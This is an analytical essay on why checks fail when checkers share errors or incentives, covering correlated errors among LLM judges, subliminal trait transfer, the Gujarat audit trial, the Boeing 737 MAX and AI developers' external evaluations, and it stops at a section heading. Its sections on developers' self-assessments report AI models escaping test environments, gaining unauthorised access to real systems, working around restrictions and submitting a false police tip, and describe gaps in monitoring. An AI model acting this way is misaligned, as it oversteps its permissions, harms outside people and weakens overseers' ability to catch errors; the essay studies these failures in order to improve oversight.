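*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges.

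The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items. Kohli estimates that it would have been right on about 94% if the judges had had the same error rates but made their errors independently. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. A developer without an answer key would not know which judge was best. When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

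Some of these errors may be defensible, because people disagreed about many of the items. But differences in how much people disagreed explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimates that a panel of ten judges was equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. The judges were five small open-weight models with two prompts each, and they chose the better of two answers. Their average correlation was 0.21. The two estimates use the same formula, so they differ because of the models and the tasks. The choice of models probably matters a lot, since leading models shared more of their errors than small ones did in the same study. The table shows results for different panels on the same 400 comparisons.

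| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority correct (ties count as wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from different companies, but together they had an effective number of only 1.4 judges. Their majority vote was still the most accurate. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number does not predict how accurate a vote will be. For example, ten people flipping coins have an effective number of ten because their flips are independent, but their majority vote is no more accurate than chance.

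An average correlation can also understate how often a whole panel fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 15 leading models in its pool were wrong on 3.3% of the questions. A standard statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs predicted 0.11%. No method of voting or of choosing which model to trust could have produced the right answer on those questions.

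Judges of a different design may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied *decision models*, which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. On the errors about which one such model, Jev, was most confident, language-model judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with an expected 50.3% if the errors had been independent. Part of this agreement may be a matter of convention, because on most of the scales the models were simply stricter than the human raters.

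### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

Two large studies found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined a leaderboard with 71 models and three wrong options per question. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even if they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that subtracts the agreement two models would reach through accuracy alone.

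Goel and colleagues also found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjustment for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. Replacing a model's judgment of itself with a similar model's may therefore leave some of the favouritism in place.

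How strong the trend looks depends on how much agreement one would expect between unrelated models. Even two students who have never met will both tend to miss the hardest question in an exam. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, adjusted for the difficulty of each question in leaderboard data like that used by Kim and colleagues. The excess agreement shrank considerably, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

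However, Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, and a misconception that every model shares looks just like a hard question. OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when analysed alone, and the similarity appeared only as models from other companies were added. They conclude that they cannot tell which explanation is right. Two models that miss the same false claim both accept it, whatever the cause. The cause does affect the remedy, because another model of similar ability is unlikely to help if the claim is simply hard.

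Later results are mixed. The table from Hossain and colleagues supports the trend, and adjusting for difficulty hardly changed the correlation among the leading models. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that the errors of its two best performers, Claude and Gemini, were nearly uncorrelated (0.12 over 62 tasks), while the weaker models' errors correlated at 0.90. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) gave 12 models common-sense problems. Failures overlapped most among the weaker open-weight models, and the top scorer, Claude Opus 4.7, was the least like the rest.

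These groups of models are too small to overturn a pattern found across hundreds, but they make it hard to assume that the pattern always holds. The evidence that models' errors correlate is much stronger than the evidence that the correlation rises with ability. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters' errors, although on different questions.

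### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Models with a common ancestor can share a bias whose cause nobody would find by reading their training data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect called *subliminal learning*. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a strong preference for cats, generates sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained only on those numbers then favors cats more than it did before.

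Cloud and colleagues generally saw this transfer only when teacher and student started from the same base model. Their explanation is that learning to imitate the teacher's numbers moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, and when the two models started out the same, the student also picks up the rest of the teacher's behaviour. A checker that searched the numbers for references to cats would find nothing.

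The effect may be fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. The trait transferred most strongly with a moderate number of added parameters, and not at all when the researchers trained the whole model. Transfer also depended on whether the student saw the same kind of instructions in training and testing. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that transfer between traits forms clusters, so a student may pick up related traits along with the teacher's.

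Subliminal learning is good evidence that common ancestry can matter when a developer trains one model on another's output, or uses a closely related model as the checker. It provides little evidence about models that different companies trained from scratch. Those models' shared mistakes may come from overlapping training text, but Hossain and colleagues could not identify the cause from their data.

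### Estimating accuracy from agreement

If judges' errors are independent, their agreement alone is enough to work out each judge's accuracy. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a widely used method that alternates between estimating the right answers and estimating each judge's error rates until the estimates stop changing.

With three judges and true-or-false questions, ordinary algebra will do. Suppose each judge is equally accurate on true and false claims. Let a be a judge's accuracy and s = 2a − 1, so that s is 0 for a coin-flipper and 1 for a perfect judge. If A₁₂ is how often judges 1 and 2 agree, independence implies that 2A₁₂ − 1 = s₁s₂. The other two pairs give similar equations, and together they yield

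s₁² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1).

If judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, then s₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so s₁ is 0.8 and the first judge is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for the second judge and 70% for the third. The calculation assumes that the judges are better than chance, because they would agree just as often if all three reversed every answer.

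Now suppose all three judges are right 80% of the time, but the second always copies the first. Those two agree on 100% of the questions, and each agrees with the independent third judge on 68%. The formula estimates 100% accuracy for the first two judges and 68% for the third, because it treats the first two judges' shared errors as correct answers and counts the third as wrong when it disagrees with them.

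A fourth judge can help expose the copying, because four judges have six pairwise agreement rates but only four accuracies to explain them. But adding more judges does not help with a mistake that fools every judge.

Shared errors also distort the Dawid–Skene method's results with real models. Gorbett and colleagues used the method to estimate an upper limit on false agreement between models, but on film reviews, the measured false agreement exceeded this limit for 51 of 78 pairs. Kohli tried the method and an accuracy-weighted vote. Even with access to the correct answers, the better of the two closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one.

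### Inspecting the same label again

Repeated inspection can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a developer asks one judge after another whether a label correctly identifies the better of two answers. Each judge passes a correct label 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. If the judges err independently, each pass quadruples the odds that the label is correct, and each fail divides them by four.

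Suppose a wrong label favours the longer answer, and the judges' shared preference for long answers makes them pass it 80% of the time. Ten inspections will typically produce eight passes and two fails, which multiplies the odds that the label is correct by 4⁶, or 4,096. A developer who started undecided would end up 99.98% sure of a wrong label. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) proves that confidence in the wrong label approaches 100% whenever a lasting shared bias makes judges pass it more than half the time.

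The calculation is better if it allows for this bias. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the judges have it. The odds then start at 4 to 1 in favour of a correct label and unbiased judges over a wrong label and biased judges. The pass rate would be 80% in either case, so no number of inspections will change those odds, as Yang and colleagues prove. Inspections can still rule out the other combinations, such as a wrong label and unbiased judges, which raises the developer's confidence in the label from 50% towards 80%, but no higher.

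Instead of another inspection, the developer could get a new label by asking someone to choose between the two answers afresh. Yang and colleagues show that this moves the odds towards the truth on average, unless the bias is exactly as strong relative to ordinary reliability in the new labels as it was in the inspections.

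## Organisations that audit themselves

Human checkers sometimes find an error and decide not to report it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must submit regular emissions audits to the regulator. Each factory used to choose and pay a private auditor, who risked losing the client by reporting a violation.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), tested a different arrangement in a two-year trial. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups, one of which kept the old rules. For the other group, they made four changes:

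- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (airborne dust and soot). The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Even if every plant the auditors reported was over the limit, the auditors had passed 52 of every 59 offenders, or 88%.

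The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Plants audited under these rules also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The regulator could order a plant to close or have its electricity cut off, so an honest audit gave the owners a reason to clean up.

The pattern of false readings suggests that the auditors' equipment was not the main problem. A faulty instrument would be wrong by a similar amount at every plant, or wrong at random, but the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied.

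The trial cannot show which change mattered most. Random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements began together, and accuracy began to affect pay only after the auditors had worked under those rules for a year. A regulator that adopted only central payment might get a much smaller improvement.

### Blindness and incentive

An audit can fail because the auditor does not see an error (*blindness*) or has a reason not to report it (*incentive*). If an auditor finds a share *d* of a company's violations and reports a share *r* of those, the regulator learns of a share *d* × *r* of all the violations.

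If an auditor finds 10% of violations and reports 90% of those, the regulator learns of 9% of all violations. The result is the same if the auditor finds 90% and reports 10% of those. The regulator can't distinguish the two auditors by counting reports, but they need different remedies. Better instruments could raise the first auditor's detection rate to 90%, and the regulator would then learn of 81% of violations. The second auditor withholds most of what it finds, so even perfect instruments would raise its figure only to 10%.

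A second auditor who misses different things helps when a violation goes unreported because the first auditor didn't see it. It helps less when the first auditor saw the violation but had a reason to keep quiet, if the company hires both on the same terms, because the second auditor then has the same reason. In practice the two causes also mix, since an auditor who would rather not find a violation may not look very hard.

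Repeating some of the auditor's measurements, as was done in Gujarat, reveals false reports of either kind. Changing the auditor's incentives helps to distinguish the causes, by showing whether the reports change too. A factory that chooses and pays its auditor can influence the audit without tampering with any instruments, so the audit is not fully external.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Official investigations found that both problems contributed to the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. On both flights, a sensor wrongly indicated a high angle of attack, and software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down in response.

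The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash that the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high. Comparing the two sensors would have revealed a fault, which would have been enough reason to switch MCAS off, since pilots can fly the aircraft without it. Boeing's redesigned software now compares the two sensors and switches MCAS off if they disagree.

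Boeing's safety analysis of mistaken MCAS activation assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. According to the Indonesian report, this assumption made a single sensor acceptable under the certification rules. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested unintended activation in a simulator, but without the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off. The analysis had also left out these alarms, several of which the Lion Air crew faced at once.

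Boeing employees also carried out much of the official review. US law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorise a manufacturer's staff to approve parts of a design on its behalf. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to a 2020 report by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general. Earlier that year, Boeing had extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser much further. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training told the inspector general that they did not. An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that were not in touch with each other.

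The FAA's engineers could not assess a change they had not heard about, but some people at Boeing had relevant knowledge and did not pass it on. A 2020 report by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA.

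Boeing had a financial reason to present MCAS as a minor addition, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. The committee also obtained a 2016 survey of Boeing staff who acted for the FAA, in which 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

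A more realistic simulator test could have corrected the assumption about pilots without changing anyone's incentives, but it would not have made Boeing disclose the 2012 result. A US law from December 2020 deals mainly with incentives, requiring the FAA to approve the manufacturer's delegated staff individually and forbidding managers from interfering with their work.

### AI developers' own assessments

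AI developers write most of their own safety assessments. They publish a *system card* with each major model, describing its tests and known problems, and they increasingly use their own models to help with this work. Anthropic disclosed in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that staff, under time pressure, had used the model to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results. It acknowledged that a misaligned model could use this role to influence its own evaluation.

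Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risks from Claude models. A model doing such a review may well find gaps and contradictions, but it is less likely to question an assumption it shares with the models under review.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that this led the company to look for similar incidents of its own. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

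The scan used an AI agent to search faster, and it missed a set of relevant transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found this set in August while collecting files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Preparing for an outside review had exposed the gap before the reviewers saw these files.

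Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. This is a rough check on the search, because one that caught only half of such incidents would have about a 6% chance of finding all four. But all four came from tests built by the same partner, so the search might still be poor at finding other kinds.

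Some of the failures happened because Anthropic didn't look closely enough. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the tests. In training, its automated monitors flagged tasks that models could solve by cheating, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms. Anthropic writes that it was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it paused changes to the environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them.

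Outside testers found another incident, which shows that an external check can cause damage as well as detect it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, which was its normal practice at the time but no longer is.

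### The false police tip

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases from its own tests and everyday work. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

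In one of these cases, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, 2026; The Business Times, *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...*, 2026). The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

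The complaint covers both kinds of failure. Any delay before someone at Anthropic noticed the tip would call for better monitoring, and any delay after that would call for a deadline for notifying the people affected. The total length of the delay does not show how much of it came before the tip was noticed and how much came after.

Anthropic published the cases, briefed the White House and notified each agency. It left out the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but the omissions make it harder for outsiders to check whether the impact was minimal.

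### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic also asks outsiders to review its risk reports. In October, METR assessed the company's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of alignment training or safeguards. Limited capabilities will provide less reassurance as models improve.

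They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues based this review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Someone who sees only a company's own report can find weak arguments and contradictions in it, but has little chance of finding an incident that the company overlooked. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and did not alter any conclusions.

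Earlier, in March, METR (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low, but it knew of some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Public use is a valuable external check, but it provides evidence only after release.

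METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covered another part of Anthropic's February report, on the risks of automating research, and was more critical. It concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Anthropic then prepared changes, and METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one so that readers could compare them.

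### Evaluators inside the company

Many outside evaluators see a model only when it is nearly ready for release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that this is too late. In July, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo points out that this happened much earlier in development, so testing the finished model could not have caught it. A model might also cause harm inside the company that built it, and how much depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone does not cover.

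*Embedded evaluators* are outsiders who work inside the company they evaluate. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give such evaluators employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published principles for outside assessors later that month, including that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors make the problems public.

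OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists their questions, which include whether training encourages models to subvert human control and whether a model's written reasoning would reveal an attempt.
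- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It will set its own priorities within the agreed access.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

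Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in enough detail to compare them with the Gujarat trial.

| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random | Both sides agree, and OpenAI approves individual staff |
| Who pays the auditor? | The plant | A central fund | Not OpenAI, though it covers computing and workspace |
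| Does a third party repeat some measurements? | No | Yes | Not in the published terms |
| Does accuracy affect pay? | No | Yes, in the second year | No |

Refusing payment removes the most direct conflict of interest that Gujarat's auditors had. But OpenAI still decides which requests for further access to grant. Transluce says it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.

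### Who pays, and who hopes to return

Critics doubt that refusing payment is enough. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from an association of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has large gaps. AEF-1 covers whether evaluators work for the developer or a direct competitor during the assessment, but not whether they recently left such a job or are negotiating for one. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months.

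One METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during an assessment of the company, but the checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman also argues that evaluators may be lenient because they want the developer to invite them back, which no rule about current payments would prevent.

A competitor of the company being assessed can also have a stake in the assessor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Mowshowitz, who welcomes the programme but finds it weaker than what Altman promised, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

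OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. The critics have mostly identified what the rules allow, and have not shown that an evaluator softened a finding. METR's blunt criticism of Anthropic is some evidence of independence, but the evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had not held a veto, because the public cannot know how many critical reviews a company with a veto would let through.

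### Access without evidence

According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers consider OpenAI's programme much narrower than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

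OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and said it covered the tools and models most important for assessing safety claims.

Even with good access, evaluators may be unable to show the public what they saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

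Readers no longer have to rely on Anthropic's account alone, but they can't check whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly, and METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The redactions may still be justified, since publishing ways to speed up AI development could be risky. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know which conclusions depend on hidden material.

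OpenAI's agreements have similar limits. Transluce's work will cover at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but Transluce cannot publish results about such models. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Both can say when such restrictions affected their conclusions. Apollo adds that OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive Transluce's full findings.

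These terms give evaluators more freedom than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. Transluce has editorial control over its report, subject to the redactions and the ban on discussing internal models.

### Whether findings change decisions

An accurate finding may also have no effect on the developer. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 after AISI had found a way around its safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and confirmed the fix in its own testing campaigns. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that AISI could not properly test the final version, which left the public to rely on OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

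A related problem is that outside review can come late. In November, when Anthropic's models of 15 July were nearly four months old, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from them had been low. But METR considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A threshold that triggers precautions does much less good if outsiders can dispute the company's judgment about whether it was crossed only months later.

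Developers present outside assessment as a way to improve their decisions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes it as protection against blind spots. OpenAI also expects its researchers to use Goodfire's findings to make training safer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but not replace them, because a company's staff know its systems best.

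Internal teams' superior knowledge is a good reason to keep them, but it does not address their incentives. The Gujarat trial suggests that accurate reports change behaviour when somebody can act on them. In that case, the regulator could shut down a plant. Transluce can take a dispute about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board-level safety committee, but the published terms do not require OpenAI to fix a problem or delay a release because of Transluce's findings.

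## Checking values, where there is no answer key

Engineers could measure emissions from Gujarat's factories, but no instrument measures whether a decision is fair. Suppose a hospital's AI system ranks patients waiting for a kidney and consistently favours younger ones. Whether this is a mistake, and what evidence could reveal it, depends on what makes a value judgment right. Philosophers disagree about that, and their main answers imply different external checks.

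| What makes a value judgment right | When the system is wrong | What could count as outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A moral fact, whatever anyone thinks | When it gets the fact wrong, even if everyone agrees with it | Moral judgments or arguments that do not share its sources of error |
| What people would endorse after reflection | When people who had considered the facts and arguments would reject its ranking | The verdicts of people who have heard the best case on each side |
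| What the people affected prefer | When patients and the public want a different ranking | Surveys, votes and choices |

### Facts, reflection and preferences

Moral realists believe that moral facts exist. If they are right, a capable AI might discover those facts, as it can discover mathematical ones. *Against Coercion* (2026) says there is a "decent chance" that humans and AI would then agree about values, but leaves open how either would discover the facts.

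A realist has trouble finding evidence that is independent of the model's errors. A language model learns its moral views largely from human writing, and humans may all be wrong in the same way. The philosopher Sharon Street has argued that natural selection shaped human values by favouring whatever helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, which may have nothing to do with moral truth. If so, asking more people may not expose the error, because they may all share it. Street takes her argument as a reason to reject realism. A realist can reply that people also reason about their moral views and have sometimes abandoned popular ones, such as the belief that slavery was acceptable.

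Other thinkers define the right values as those people would hold after reflection. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed aiming AI at humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) criticises this approach for treating disagreements about values as mistakes that a clearer view would remove. If some of these disagreements are not mistakes, there may be no single set of values for an AI to get right.

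The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, learned mainly from what people do. Outside evidence is easiest to collect on this view because developers can ask the people affected. But *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats preferences as evidence about how an AI should behave, not as the final standard, and points out that a system can follow the majority's values while imposing serious burdens on minorities.

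People's preferences can also stop being independent evidence. If patients learn what is fair from the same model that ranks them, the model has influenced their answers to any survey about fairness.

Someone who thinks there are no moral truths can still correct a moral practice. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) notes that they can judge the practice by its effects, such as whether it promotes cooperation. Researchers can measure effects, but deciding which ones to count is another value judgment.

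### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls described the method of reflective equilibrium in 1971. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A person starts with *considered judgments*, which they made when they were informed and calm and had nothing to gain. They then look for principles that would explain these judgments. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise one or the other, until all their principles and judgments agree.

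In the hospital example, the judgment that a 30-year-old should come before an 80-year-old suggests a principle of saving as many years of life as possible. But under this principle, a disabled patient with a short life expectancy would also come after a healthy patient of the same age. Someone who finds that unfair has to change the principle or accept the result. Rawls favoured a *wide* version of the method, in which the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for them, and relevant theories from fields like psychology.

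Reflective equilibrium, like a language model's self-checks, finds contradictions. Richard Brandt objected that nobody has given a reason to think people's initial moral convictions are credible, so the result could be a coherent fiction. Kelly and McGrath give the example of a person who judges, after due consideration, that morality requires killing at random. The standard method has no rule that excludes this judgment.

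Norman Daniels, who developed wide reflective equilibrium, added the condition that a background theory supports a principle only if the theory rests at least partly on something other than the judgments the principle was meant to fit. This condition resembles the definition of an external check. For example, if someone adopts a theory of fairness because it favours young patients, the theory adds no support for favouring them.

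The public's judgments about particular cases can also provide some independence, because most people have no theory to defend, whereas philosophers may adjust their judgments to fit their theories. In one experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the order and wording of moral problems swayed professional philosophers, and expertise in the topic did not reduce the effect. Defenders of the method reply that anyone who learns of such a bias can allow for it in further reflection. Peter Singer objects that a method that can accommodate every criticism this way is "close to vacuous".

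Two careful people can also reach different equilibria. T. M. Scanlon suggests tracing where they diverged and asking who made the better decision there. That may reveal a mistake, but he accepts that both views may be equally justified. A model that still disagreed with its developers after such an inquiry would not necessarily be wrong.

### Principles that the model interprets

In 2022 Anthropic introduced *Constitutional AI*, a way of training a model on written principles. The model answered a request, criticised its answer using one of the principles, rewrote it, and trained on the rewritten answers. In a later stage it compared pairs of answers, and its choices replaced human judgments of which answer was less harmful, though people still judged helpfulness. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the 2023 version as a system that "supervises itself", as Çıtak (2026) reports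 in *Anthropic overhauls Claude's Constitution with new safety ethics principles*.

The principles came from outside the model. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), Anthropic drew the 2023 list from sources that included the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and DeepMind's rules for its chatbot Sparrow. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, compares the method with Rawls's, in which principles and judgments correct each other. Brophy finds that the method uses the principles to correct the model's judgments but does not use the judgments to revise the principles.

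In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a long document that explains which values it wants Claude to have and why. Claude uses this constitution to write training conversations and rank possible answers, and Anthropic can train later models on those conversations and rankings. So although people choose the constitution's wording, much of what it means in practice depends on how Claude interprets it.

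The constitution asks Claude to balance honesty with compassion. If Claude took this to permit comforting falsehoods, it would write examples that contained them and rank those examples highly. Further rounds of Claude's own rankings would not expose the misreading, because its answers would fit the constitution as Claude understood it. A person who read the examples could notice the misreading.

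Anthropic also asked earlier Claude models for comments while writing the document. Claude's approval is weak evidence that the values are right, because a model trained to hold a value will probably endorse it whether or not it is good. An objection would be more informative, since the training did not aim to produce it.

In its constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to put safety, meaning not undermining human oversight, above Claude's own ethics. The reason it gives is that current models may cause harm through "mistaken beliefs, flaws in their values, or limited understanding of context"; it does not claim that safety is ultimately more important. A model with flawed values would use those same values to decide whether to accept a correction, so the correction has to work even when the model disagrees with it.

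Human oversight is an external check on errors Claude picked up in training, but not on mistakes Anthropic's staff made in writing the constitution. To catch those, Anthropic sought comments from outside experts and published the full text for others to criticise.

### Having AI systems do alignment research

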